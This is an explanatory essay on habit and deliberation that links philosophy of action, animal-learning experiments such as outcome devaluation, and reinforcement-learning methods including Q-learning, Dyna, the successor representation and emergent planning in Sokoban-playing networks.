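# Habit, deliberation and the explanation of learned behaviour by an agent's values

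## What do habit, deliberation and rationalisation mean?

Habit and deliberation are two ways a person or an animal can come to act. Someone who deliberates works out what each available action would bring about and takes the one whose results she wants most. Someone who acts from habit does what she has often done before in the same surroundings, without working anything out. Psychologists have studied the difference for more than a century, largely in rats, and neuroscientists now describe it using the mathematics of machine learning. The difference also matters to philosophers, because people ordinarily explain an action by saying what the agent wanted, and a habit can produce a result the agent did not want.

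Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, gives the example of a person who habitually flips on the light when she walks into a room, because light is usually useful. One evening she wants the room dark because a baby is asleep in it, but she flips the switch anyway.

She had no desire for light tonight, and she wasn't mistaken about what the switch does. If someone had asked her at the door, she would have said to leave it alone. That leaves her history to explain the act. On earlier evenings light followed the flick and she was glad of it. In Cushman's account, each such occasion strengthened the link between entering a room and reaching for the switch, so that she no longer has to consult a desire ("I need light") or a belief ("switches cause light"). Her values still seem to have something to do with the act, since she would hardly have the habit if she had never cared about seeing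 where she was going. Whether that is enough to explain the act by her values depends on what "habit", "values" and "rationalise" mean, and writers use all three words in more than one way.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

The plainest vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, which studies how an animal or machine can learn to choose actions that bring reward and avoid punishment. Dolan and Dayan (2013) set it out in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a review of the experimental work. A state is the situation the agent is in, such as standing in a dark doorway. An action is something the agent can do there. A reward is the immediate worth to the agent of what follows the action. It depends on the agent's condition, so water is worth more to a thirsty animal. A policy is the rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state, or how likely it is to take each one.

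A policy does not specify how the agent arrives at its choices. On an ordinary evening, one person may think "it is dark, I want to see, the switch will help" and flip the switch, while another flips it without thinking. They follow the same policy in that state, and an onlooker could not tell them apart.

Dolan and Dayan give two conditions for calling an action goal-directed. The action must reflect knowledge of what it leads to, and the agent must want that outcome at the moment of choice. A habit is a learned response that a situation triggers, and that persists for a time after the agent stops wanting its outcome. Past reward formed it, and it does not depend on the outcome's current value. An action is not goal-directed merely because the agent knows what it leads to. The person at the nursery door knows that the switch turns on the light, but that knowledge is not what moves her hand.

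Habits are less crude than the example suggests, because they can depend closely on local cues. Drummond and Niv, in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, point out that someone walking home on autopilot still turns left at the correct corner. They also describe a slip in which a commuter who has moved house, deep in conversation with a friend, takes the turn towards the old address. In both slips, the change does not affect the cues that trigger the response (a doorway, a junction). A parent who spent every evening in the nursery might well acquire the opposite habit.

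Behaviour also doesn't divide neatly into habit and deliberation. Cushman thinks the idea of an action controlled entirely by habit is a caricature, and that people mostly plan within a set of options that habit, instinct and social norms have already narrowed. A parent may plan the visit to the nursery, down to taking off her shoes, but flip the switch out of habit on the way in.

### Thorndike and Tolman

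The division goes back to a dispute among American psychologists. In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) proposed the law of effect: when satisfaction closely follows a response, the response becomes more firmly connected with the situation and more likely to recur in it, while discomfort weakens the connection. He also proposed a law of exercise, under which repetition strengthens the connection too. He thought a cat whose box opens one second after it turns a button will soon form the habit, while a cat that must wait five hundred seconds almost certainly never will. Thorndike held that these two laws account for all learning, including human reasoning. On his view, satisfaction strengthens the connection between situation and response without becoming part of what the animal learns. As the psychologist Eliot Hearst puts it, the animals did not come to "expect" anything; loosely speaking,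 they came to "feel like" making the response. The person at the nursery door fits this account fairly well.

Edward Tolman, who worked at Berkeley, answered that rats learn what their actions lead to. Part of his evidence was latent learning, which doesn't show until the animal has a use for it. *Tell me why*, a paper on memory, describes the experiment that he and Honzik ran on three groups of hungry rats in a maze. Rats that found food at the end from the first day got steadily faster, and rats that never found food improved little. The third group found nothing for ten days and food on the eleventh, then caught up with the rats that had always been fed and even outpaced them. They had evidently learned something about the maze before any food arrived, though a defender of Thorndike could appeal to repetition, or to the small reward of getting out. Dolan and Dayan describe another experiment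 that is harder to explain that way. Thirsty animals pressed a lever for either water or a salt solution when they had no need of salt. When experimenters later deprived them of salt, the animals that had worked for the salt solution pressed more eagerly than those that had worked for water, even though the lever now delivered nothing. Both groups had pressed the lever and quenched their thirst, so the difference must come from what the lever used to deliver. It is safest to say that rats "know" what their actions lead to only in a thin sense, meaning that what they do depends on what an action has led to and on whether they now want that. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that Tolman meant his famous maps as metaphors for causal relations that a psychologist could chart, not as maps in a rat's head.

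### Habit and "model-free"

"Habitual" and "model-free" may not mean the same thing, although many writers now treat them as if they did. "Habitual" describes behaviour, while "model-free" describes a way of computing. An experimenter establishes that a response is a habit by finding that it persists when the animal no longer wants its outcome, whatever process is responsible. In model-free learning, the agent learns from experienced reward how valuable an action is, without learning what the action leads to. It stores a cached value, which is an estimate of the future reward that follows the action, with no record of what that reward was. Deliberation, in computational terms, is planning, or model-based control, in which the agent chooses by using a learned model of what actions lead to, together with the current worth of those outcomes.

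Drummond and Niv present model-free learning as the formal version of Thorndike's theory. In both, past reward shapes the response, and the agent doesn't store what the outcome was. But Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood (2021), in *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, point out that on the classic conception a cue triggers a response directly, while in a model-free learner the cue calls up a stored value and the agent acts on that. They also report rival proposals, including one on which people fall back on practised actions because they have the goal of acting quickly and easily. Later experimental work gives more reason to doubt that habits are model-free. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, argue that habitual behaviour, once established, has little in common with model-free learning. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working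 memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed data from 594 people and found a slow, habit-like process that tracked how often an action had followed a stimulus, regardless of whether the action had been rewarded.

This affects how the light switch example relates to values. If model-free learning produced the flick, the person has stored a quantity that represents how good flipping has been, so in a sense she still "values" flipping. If repetition alone produced it, she has stored only a connection of a certain strength, and her values would explain, at most, why she flipped the switch so often in the first place.

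### What it is to rationalise an action

In the philosophy of action, following Donald Davidson, to rationalise an action is to explain it by the reasons for which the agent acted. The word does not imply bad faith in this sense. If someone turns on a light to find her keys, her wanting the keys and her believing that the light will let her see them rationalise what she does. Such an explanation is true only if the agent acted on the reasons it cites, and did not merely have them.

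Psychologists use the word for something close to the reverse. In Cushman's definition, rationalisation starts from an action already performed and "concocts the beliefs or desires that would have made it rational". The person in the nursery, hearing the baby stir, might say that she had wanted to check its breathing. She may be quite sincere, and she may go on to adopt the desire she has just made up. (Cushman thinks that such fictions are often useful, which is a further claim and no part of the definition.)

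Economists use the related word "rationalisable" for choices that some stable set of preferences would produce. The definition doesn't require that the person consulted those preferences or would recognise them. A fixed preference for lit rooms over dark ones would lead her to flick the switch tonight and every other evening, but it would be wrong as a description of what she wants tonight.

The claim that values can "rationalise" a habit may be true in one sense and false in another. A reasons explanation must correctly identify what moved the agent, whereas the preferences an economist assigns only have to fit the pattern of choices. In psychology, an explanation counts as post hoc rationalisation because of how the person arrived at it, so it could still be correct by luck. An easy mistake is to infer that someone acted on certain preferences because they fit what she did.

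### What "the agent's values" might be

"Values" is the most slippery word of all, because in reinforcement learning it means expected reward and in ordinary speech it means what people hold dear. An explanation of a habit by the agent's values could refer to any of these:

- the reward signal that trained the agent, which for the light switch is whatever made a lit room better than a dark one on each past evening;
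- the cached values that the training left behind, which, if habits store any, put flipping the switch well above leaving it alone;
- the agent's present desires, which tonight favour darkness;
- what the agent endorses on reflection, when she considers what she would have herself want and do.

In Cushman's example, past rewards and the cached value favour flicking the switch, while her present desire and reflection are against it. Small changes to the story can separate reward from cached value, and desire from reflection. Suppose the light wakes the baby, who cries for an hour. The reward on this occasion is sharply negative, but the cached value sums up years of uneventful evenings and may fall only a little, so it can stay positive for a while even though the reward that trains it was negative. Or suppose she has dropped her phone by the cot and badly wants the light on, though she thinks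 on reflection that the phone can wait. Now her desire agrees with her habit, and only her considered judgement is against them. If she then flips the switch from habit, she has a desire that would have made the act reasonable but did not produce it.

Some desires also depend on others. She wants darkness because she wants the baby to sleep, and she presumably wants that for the baby's sake. Her underlying values are the things she cares about for their own sake, so they don't include darkness. Her past rewards and cached values may not match her underlying values either.

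Such gaps are common among adults too. Thorndike warned that what satisfies an animal is not the same as what is good for it, and named excitement, overeating and drunkenness as three very potent human satisfiers. He counted a state as satisfying if the animal does nothing to avoid it and often acts to attain or preserve it, whether or not the animal is better off. Melnikoff and colleagues cite figures showing that about 70 per cent of smokers say they want to quit, but fewer than one in ten succeed in a given year. People often attribute much of this gap to habit, but the figures alone don't establish how much habit contributes.

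Reflection may not be fully independent of habit either. Melnikoff and colleagues describe work by Verplanken and Sui, who found higher self-esteem in people who felt that habits tied to their values, such as buying ecological products, reflected their true selves. People may repeat actions that express values they already hold, but they may also infer their values partly from noticing what they repeat. To the extent that they do, asking a person what she values is a poor independent check on an explanation of her habits.

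## How do cached values differ from planning?

Caching and planning are two ways to work out the total reward an agent can expect if it takes a certain action now and chooses well afterwards. Reinforcement learning researchers write this quantity as Q(s,a), where s is the agent's current state and a is the action. A model-free learner estimates Q from the rewards it receives and caches the result, while a planner calculates Q from what it has learned about the consequences of its actions.

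The standard model-free method is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. After each action, the learner revises one stored value:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The arrow means that the quantity on the right replaces the old value of Q(s,a). The reward that followed the action is r, and s′ is the state the agent reached. The term max Q(s′,a′) is the highest value the agent has stored for any action a′ in that state, and it serves as an estimate of all the reward still to come. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less than immediate reward. The expression in square brackets is the reward prediction error, which is what the agent received plus what it now expects, minus what it expected before. The learning rate α (alpha), also between 0 and 1, determines how far the stored value moves in response to that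 error.

A planner gets Q from a different equation, which Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, a survey of the mathematics and its uses in neuroscience, trace to the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) [R(s′) + γ max Q(s′,a′)]

Here P(s′|s,a) is the transition probability, the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. R(s′) is the reward for reaching s′, at its current worth to the agent. Σ means that the planner works out the bracket for every state that might follow, weights each result by its probability, and adds them up. Since Q appears on both sides, the planner can't get the answer in one pass unless the action ends the episode. One method, value iteration, starts with guesses for every state and applies the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing appreciably.

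### The lever and the chain

Suppose a rat can press a lever for a food pellet worth 10 or pull a chain for sugar water worth 6. Each action ends the trial, so there is no later reward and the γ term drops out. If α is 0.5 and both cached values start at zero, the first press moves the lever's value halfway from 0 to 10, which is 5. The second press raises it to 7.5 and the third to 8.75. Three pulls raise the chain's value to 3, then 4.5, then 5.25.

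Now an experimenter makes the pellet worthless to the rat, away from the lever. With real rats, one way to do this is to let the animal eat the food and then make it ill. The table compares a model-free learner with a planner, assuming for simplicity that the planner needs only one try to learn what an action produces.

| Stage | Lever, cached | Chain, cached | Lever, planned | Chain, planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
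| One try of each | 5 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Two tries of each | 7.5 | 4.5 | 10 | 6 |
| Three tries of each | 8.75 | 5.25 | 10 | 6 |
| Pellet made worthless elsewhere | 8.75 | 5.25 | 0 | 6 |
| One press for a worthless pellet | 4.375 | 5.25 | 0 | 6 |

The planner switches to the chain at once, because it looks up what the lever produces and finds that the pellet is now worth nothing. The model-free learner still has a stored value of 8.75 for the lever, so it presses it. It gets a prediction error, 0 − 8.75, only after this press, and half of that error reduces the lever's stored value to 4.375. This is below the chain's 5.25, so the learner pulls the chain on the next trial.

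The model-free learner recovers this quickly only because α is large. If the values had settled at 10 and 6 and the learning rate were 0.1, it would press five times for worthless pellets before the lever's value (by then about 5.9) dropped below the chain's. But the two methods differ in their first choice after the change, and no learning rate can help a model-free learner there. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, stress that the difference is categorical, not one of learning speed.

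A rat that relies on model-free learning can't lower the value of everything that used to produce pellets when it learns to dislike them, because a value of 8.75 might have come from pellets or from anything else of similar worth. The problem is worse for longer sequences. As Drummond and Niv explain, a cached value is a sum over future rewards, and the agent has not stored the parts of the sum, so it can't remove the part that has changed.

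The correction also spreads slowly to earlier actions. Suppose the rat must walk down a corridor to reach the lever. On its first trip after the change, it updates the value of entering the corridor using the lever's old value, which is still high. It then presses the lever, gets the worthless pellet, and lowers the lever's value. The value of entering the corridor begins to fall only on the second trip.

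### Why the two agree when nothing changes

If the pellet had kept its value, nobody could have told the two rats apart by their choices. After three tries of each action, both prefer the lever. With more practice, their values for the lever also converge, since the gap between the cached value and 10 halves with every press.

The agreement holds beyond this example. A model-free learner's values stop drifting when its prediction errors average zero. At that point, Q(s,a) equals the average of r + γ max Q(s′,a′) over the rewards and next states that follow the action. Each s′ occurs with probability P(s′|s,a), so this average equals the right-hand side of the planner's equation. When γ is below 1, only one set of values satisfies that equation for every state and action. A learner whose values have stopped drifting must therefore have the same values as a planner with an accurate model.

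Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning settles on these values with probability 1 under certain conditions. The agent must keep trying every action in every state, and its learning rate must shrink at a suitable pace. The rate must shrink slowly enough that the agent can still correct any early error, and quickly enough that chance variation in reward eventually stops moving the values. A fixed rate of 0.5 works for the lever only because the pellet is always worth exactly 10. If the reward varied from press to press, the cached value would keep changing.

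Choices made before the values settle also do little to distinguish the methods, because a planner that learns its model slowly may improve at the same rate as a model-free learner that updates its values quickly. To distinguish them by their choices, an experimenter has to change something after training and let the agent learn of the change without performing the trained action. If the agent discovers the change by pressing the lever, both methods will respond to it.

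The change need not be in the agent's surroundings. At the nursery door, only the person's wish for light has changed.

### What each method costs

An agent using cached values needs very little computation at the moment of choice, because it only compares the values stored for the available actions and takes the action with the highest. A planner that examines every possible sequence of actions soon has too many to check, since two options at each of twenty steps already make more than a million. Value iteration avoids listing sequences, but Carvalho and colleagues point out that the work in each sweep grows with the number of actions multiplied by the square of the number of states. They describe tree search as a compromise, in which the planner looks ahead only from its present state and uses rules of thumb, which may include cached values, to decide which branches to explore.

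Caching also takes less memory. For a maze with 100 squares and four possible moves in each, a model-free learner needs 400 values. A planner with a complete table of transition probabilities needs 40,000 entries, plus a reward for each square. Most of those entries would be zero, since a move can only lead to a neighbouring square, so a planner could store far fewer.

A planner makes better use of data than a model-free learner, which uses each experience once, to adjust one value, and then discards it. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* describes model-free methods as "data-hungry". A planner can combine separate experiences, such as learning on Monday that a lever produces pellets and on Tuesday that pellets make it ill. Kool, Cushman and Gershman, in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning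 Systems*, give the example of a blocked road. The planner changes one part of its map, and its next calculation revises the value of every route that used the road, whereas the model-free learner has to relearn those values from experience. These advantages depend on a good model, which can be hard to learn in a complicated environment.

The drawbacks of caching values and of planning suggest that there could be methods in between. An agent might plan in advance, or store a half-finished calculation instead of the final value.

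### Dyna: learning from imagined experience

Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture, published in 1991, does the first of these. A Dyna agent chooses actions by cached values, like a model-free learner, but it also simulates actions between real ones. It picks a state and an action, uses a learned model to predict what would follow, and applies the ordinary Q-learning update to the result.

In the lever example, after learning that pellets are now worthless, the rat might imagine pressing the lever while in its home cage. Its model predicts a pellet, which is now worth zero, so the update lowers the lever's cached value from 8.75 to 4.375. The rat then pulls the chain at its first opportunity, without having touched the lever since the pellets lost their worth. Its behaviour at that moment would be indistinguishable from a planner's.

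The effect of imagined practice depends on what the agent imagines. If it replayed an old lever press exactly as it happened, with a reward of 10, the lever's value would rise to 9.375. To benefit from the practice, the agent has to combine its memory of what the lever does with the pellet's present worth.

Dyna can adapt to any change that its model captures if it has enough imagined experience. Russek and colleagues confirmed this by simulating agents in mazes where a reward appeared somewhere new, a barrier blocked a familiar route, or a larger reward appeared in a part of the maze that the agent had learned to avoid. With enough imagined practice between decisions, Dyna chose the right route in all three cases. With too little, it behaved like a model-free learner and failed in all three. Researchers could test for this in people or animals by shortening their rest, or keeping them busy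 during it, and seeing whether they become less flexible. A planner that calculates at the moment of choice shouldn't be affected.

Sutton's idea appeals to neuroscientists partly because of replay in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. While rats rest or sleep, the hippocampus repeats sequences of activity that first appeared as they moved through a maze. Russek and colleagues consider this well suited to Dyna-like learning, but find it unrealistic that all flexible behaviour depends on replay.

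### The successor representation: storing where actions lead

Peter Dayan proposed the other kind of compromise in 1993. An agent with a successor representation stores predictions of the states it will visit, and keeps them separate from what those states are worth. For each state s and each possible later state s′ it holds a number M(s,s′), which is how much time it expects to spend in s′ after starting from s, with later visits discounted by γ. The value of a state is then

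V(s) = Σ M(s,s′) R(s′)

V(s) is the value of being in state s, given that the agent goes on behaving as it usually does. The agent calculates it by multiplying the time it predicts it will spend in each future state by the current reward there, and adding up the products. This takes much less work than searching through sequences of actions.

Suppose the lever and the chain are in separate rooms, and the rat starts in a hall with a doorway to each. Let γ be 0.9. The rat enters the lever room from the left doorway and has a pellet one step later, so the left doorway's entry for the pellet is 0.9. The right doorway's entry for the sugar water is also 0.9, because the rat reaches it in the same number of steps. The left doorway is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the right doorway 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so the rat goes left.

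As soon as a rat that plans learns that the pellet has become worthless, it recalculates the left doorway's value as 0.9 × 0 = 0 and goes right. A rat with only a cached value for each doorway would go left again.

Suppose instead that the pellet keeps its worth, but the experimenter swaps the outcomes, so that the lever gives sugar water and the chain gives the pellet. The experimenter carries the rat into each room to learn this, so it never passes through a doorway. The rat updates its predictions for the rooms, but it still predicts that the left doorway leads to the pellet. It works out 9 for the left and 5.4 for the right, and wrongly goes left. A planner would link the left doorway to the lever room, and the lever room to sugar water, and go right.

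The successor representation can fail even when only a reward changes and the outcomes stay where they were. Suppose the chain room in the original arrangement also has a button that delivers salt. The rat has no need of salt and never presses the button. The experimenter then deprives the rat of salt, which makes salt worth 20. The rat's predictions describe what it usually does after going through the right doorway, and that has never included getting salt. Its entry for salt is zero, which multiplied by 20 is still zero, so the rat goes left for its pellet. A planner considers what it could do in the chain room as well as what it usually does there, so it finds the salt.

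| Method | Follows a change in reward? | Follows a change in what leads to what? | Follows a change that calls for a new way of behaving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached values | No | No | No |
| Dyna | With enough imagined practice | With enough imagined practice | With enough imagined practice |
| Successor representation | Yes | No | No |
| Planning | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table describes the agent's first choice after a change it has learned about elsewhere. Russek and colleagues found the same pattern for the basic successor representation in their simulated mazes, and adjusting its settings never let it pass a test it had failed. They also designed two extensions. One recalculates the predictions before each choice from a record of what leads directly to what. This solves the problem of the swapped outcomes but not that of the salt, because it still assumes that the agent will behave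 as before. The other revises the predictions through imagined practice, as Dyna revises values. With enough practice it passed all three tests, and with little practice it could still adjust to a simple change in reward.

A successor representation takes more memory than cached values, with 10,000 entries for the 100-square maze instead of 400. It gives the agent most of the flexibility that psychologists have looked for in their experiments, so a rat that stops pressing a lever when its food loses its worth may be planning, or it may be multiplying a stored prediction by a new reward. Russek and colleagues note that the evidence for model-based behaviour has typically come from changes in reward, so the successor representation could account for a good part of it.

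They also had a biological reason to take the idea seriously. Bursts of activity in the brain's dopamine cells resemble the reward prediction errors of model-free learning. A textbook planner doesn't use such a signal to calculate long-run value, yet several experiments link dopamine to flexible choice. If the brain feeds predictions about future states into the same error-driven learning, one circuit could support both habitual and flexible behaviour.

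### Testing the successor representation in people

The successor representation can adjust to a new reward but not to a new sequence of events, so it makes an unusual prediction about human mistakes. Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) tested this prediction in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes the kind of task involved. Participants first see two sequences of three pictures, A–B–C and D–E–F, and learn that the first ends in a larger reward than the second. They then see more sequences that begin at the second picture, B or E. Finally, they choose whether to start from A or D.

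Between the two rounds, the experimenter makes one of two changes. In the reward condition, the experimenter swaps the rewards, so that C now gives a small reward and F a large one. In the transition condition, C and F keep their rewards, but B now leads to F and E leads to C. The participant should now choose D in both conditions. Participants don't see A or D during the second round, so a learner with cached values for the starting pictures will still choose A in both conditions, while a planner will choose D. A learner with a successor representation will choose D in the reward condition but A in the transition condition, as with the rat in front of the two doorways.

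In two experiments, Momennejad and colleagues found that people changed their preference more readily when the rewards had changed than when the sequence of states had. Neither pure caching nor perfect planning predicts that difference. But people often adjusted to a new sequence too, which they shouldn't be able to do with only a successor representation, which stores predictions of future states. The results better fit a mixture in which people use these stored predictions and correct them through planning or replay.

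A planner could also show this pattern if it learned about rewards faster than it learned about sequences. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, which used a similar task, included a simulation of such a planner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. Comparing the reward and transition conditions won't rule out this kind of planner. A better test would change only a reward, as with the salt, so that the best response is one the person had stopped making. The planner should adapt easily, while someone relying on a successor representation should struggle unless she had kept trying the neglected option.

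Even if people store predictions of this kind, it is unclear how they learn them. In *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025) note that researchers have often assumed a step-by-step update like the one in Q-learning, mostly without testing it against alternatives. Their study used people's reaction times on each trial to investigate how people learn these predictions.

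The successor representation complicates the view that habits are cut off from what the agent wants. Someone who relies on it acts on her present wants, using expectations she formed in the past about where things lead. But it would not explain the slip at the nursery door. A person who predicted that the switch would turn on the light, and multiplied that prediction by her dislike of light tonight, would leave the switch alone.

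### Planning in networks trained without a model

"Model-free" can describe how an agent learns or how it chooses. An agent with a table of cached values is model-free in both senses, because it learns the values from reward and can only look them up when it chooses. Model-free training of a neural network adjusts the strengths of the network's connections so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely, and no one supplies a model or trains the network to predict what happens next. But this training doesn't specify how the finished network chooses actions, so the network might come to predict consequences if doing so helps to earn reward.

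In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) looked for signs of planning in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and makes the puzzle unsolvable. Their network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has an internal memory laid out like the board and runs several rounds of computation before each move. Its design doesn't copy any planning method.

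After a billion steps of training, the DRC network solved 99 per cent of puzzles it had not seen before. An agent with a built-in ability to simulate the future solved 84 per cent, and a network designed to imitate value iteration solved 56 per cent. The DRC had trained on puzzles with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5 per cent on puzzles with seven. Guez and colleagues also made the DRC stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a puzzle, which gave it time to compute but no new information. This improved its results on medium-difficulty puzzles by about 5 per cent. A simpler recurrent network did not improve with the delay.

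Guez and colleagues chose to judge planning by behaviour. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly because of its inner workings. Even if one accepts their results, there is reason to look inside the network, since a large collection of learned rules of thumb might also do well on new puzzles and improve with extra time. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports a repeat of the training in which the benefit of extra time appeared within the first 70 million steps, then grew for hard puzzles and shrank for medium ones.

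In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a DRC. They counted an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. Under this definition, an agent can predict consequences without a separate model of the world.

They first tested whether the network's internal activity contained information about its future moves. For each square of the board, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from this activity the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, if it ever would. Another probe predicted which way the player would next push a box from that square. Both did far better than probes given only the board, so the activity contained information about future moves that such probes could not read from the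 puzzle itself. The predictions for all the squares together usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

Bush and colleagues then watched these paths develop. The network extended several at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Sometimes it began with an obvious route that wouldn't work and replaced it with a longer one that would. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour became more accurate with each round of computation, as one would expect if it was still planning.

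A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the most important experiment was an intervention. Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route and a long route to the same result. The network normally took the short one. They altered its internal activity to mark squares on the short route as places the player would never go and the start of the long route as the way ahead. When they altered the third of the network's three layers, it solved the puzzle by the long route 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 27.8 per cent when they inserted random patterns of similar strength. Steering the route of a box was harder. It succeeded 56.2 to 80.6 per cent of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 4.1 to 31.5 per cent for random patterns.

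This is good evidence that the network holds something like a plan and acts on it, though Bush and colleagues had to suppress the short route at every step. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it rests largely on examples in which a bad route gave way to a better one. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examines the mechanism in the same kind of network, and attributes the plan to particular channels of activity and its growth to particular sets of connections. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

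By the test that psychologists apply to rats, such a network's behaviour would count as a habit, even though the network plans. It can respond to changes in the puzzle that it can see, and Bush and colleagues give examples in which it revised its plan when walls appeared or vanished. But without further training it can't respond to a change in the worth of a box on a target, because its only input is the board and the reward affected it only by shaping its connections during training. If the experimenters decided that boxes on targets were worth nothing, it would go on planning skilfully how to put them there.

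## How do experiments tell a habit from a goal-directed action?

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food pellets may be pressing to get them, or pressing may have become its automatic response to the chamber. The behaviour looks the same either way. In 1981, the psychologists Adams and Dickinson published a way to tell which it is, called the outcome-devaluation test. The experimenter trains a rat to press for food, makes the food unwanted, and then sees whether the rat still presses. Researchers have since adapted the test for people, but those results are much harder to interpret.

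### The outcome-devaluation test

Once the rat has learned to press for pellets, the experimenter devalues the pellets in the rat's home cage, where there is no lever. The experimenter can either let the rat eat pellets until it wants no more, or let it eat some and then make it sick with lithium chloride, so that it comes to dislike them. The rat then returns to the chamber and can press the lever as before, but no pellets arrive. Psychologists call a test without reward an extinction test.

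As in the example of the lever and the chain, even a rat acting from habit would soon press less if pressing produced food it no longer liked, so the experimenter withholds the pellets. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that the change in the food should directly affect pressing only if the rat knows what pressing produces and takes the food's current value into account.

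Any rat will press a lever less once food stops coming, and a rat that has just been ill or has a full stomach may be sluggish, so the experimenter needs a comparison. One design gives the rat two actions that earn different foods, and devalues only one food. Another gives every rat one food for pressing and a second food for free. *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Action*, a set of lecture notes, describes an experiment of this second kind that Dickinson discussed in 1985. The experimenters devalued the earned food for one group and the free food for another. Both groups had gone through devaluation and were pressing without reward, so any general effects of these should have been the same in each group. The rats that had lost their taste for the earned food pressed less than the others, and Dickinson concluded that knowledge of what the lever produced was controlling their behaviour.

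In another test, the rats could earn food again. This is a useful check because a rat that still likes the food will start working for it.

The rats did not stop pressing altogether. Dickinson wrote much later that some of the pressing had seemed "impervious to outcome devaluation" and that he and his colleagues had suspected it was habitual. The lecture notes sensibly conclude that habit and goal-directed control are processes that can both contribute to the same behaviour. When researchers call a group of rats goal-directed, they usually mean that the rats pressed less than the comparison group.

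The devaluation test gives much better evidence of goal-directed action than of habit. If a rat presses less for the devalued food than for another, it must have used some knowledge of what the lever produces. If it presses equally for both, it may have formed a habit, but it may instead still like the food or have forgotten which lever produces it. Experimenters infer a habit from the absence of a difference, which a badly run experiment can also produce. De Wit and colleagues point out that behaviour alone cannot distinguish a strong habit from weak goal-directed control.

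### Contingency degradation

A second test changes the effect of the action while keeping the value of the food the same. Suppose a rat has a one in twenty chance of getting a pellet in any second when it presses, and no chance otherwise. The experimenter then starts giving free pellets, with the same chance, in the seconds when the rat is not pressing. Pellets follow presses as often as before, but the rat no longer gains anything by pressing. Psychologists call this contingency degradation, where the contingency is the dependence of the food on the action. Dolan and Dayan note that a goal-directed animal should press less. On Thorndike's account, the animal should keep pressing, because satisfaction still follows the response as often as before.

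Free food may also reduce pressing by filling the rat up or keeping it busy at the food tray. An experimenter can allow for this by adding a second lever that earns sugar water. Free pellets make pressing the pellet lever pointless, but the rat still has to press the second lever to get sugar water.

Contingency degradation distinguishes planning from the use of cached values less clearly than devaluation does. The rat learns about the free pellets in the chamber, while it is able to press. If a model-free learner had one cached value for pressing and another for doing something else, the free pellets would raise the second value until it matched the first, and the learner would no longer prefer the lever. A gradual decline in pressing is therefore weaker evidence of planning than an immediate drop after devaluation.

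### Overtraining in rats

In 1982, Adams reported that in the devaluation test, rats pressed less for a devalued food after moderate training but went on pressing for it after extensive training. This became the classic evidence that an action starts out goal-directed and turns into a habit with repetition. Dickinson and others reported the same pattern in later experiments.

The schedule of reward matters as well as the amount of training. On a ratio schedule, the rat earns food by making a certain number of presses. On an interval schedule, food becomes available after a certain time and the next press collects it. Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022) note in *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans* that interval schedules tend to produce habits faster for a comparable amount of training. A likely reason is that pressing faster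 earns little extra food on an interval schedule, so the rat has less opportunity to notice that its food depends on what it does. If food becomes available about every ten seconds, a rat that presses five times a second gets hardly more than one that presses once a second, whereas if every tenth press earns food, the faster rat gets five times as much.

Extensive training does not always produce a habit. Colwill and Rescorla reported in 1985 that extensively trained rats remained sensitive to devaluation, and de Wit and colleagues cite a later experiment in which rats stayed goal-directed because they had a choice of responses during training. The successful demonstrations of habit in animals used only one response and one outcome. Perhaps moving between two levers repeatedly reminds a rat that they produce different things. Using two actions with two outcomes allows experimenters to make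 comparisons within a single animal, but it may also prevent the habit they want to study.

### What brain lesions add

If habit and goal-directed control are different processes, brain damage might remove one and leave the other. Researchers have tested this in rats by making lesions, small areas of deliberate damage. Much of this work concerns the dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain that receives signals from the cortex. According to the review *Dorsal Striatal Circuits for Habits, Compulsions and Addictions*, the inner part (the dorsomedial striatum) receives signals from frontal areas such as the orbitofrontal cortex, while the outer part (the dorsolateral striatum) receives them mainly from areas concerned with touch and movement.

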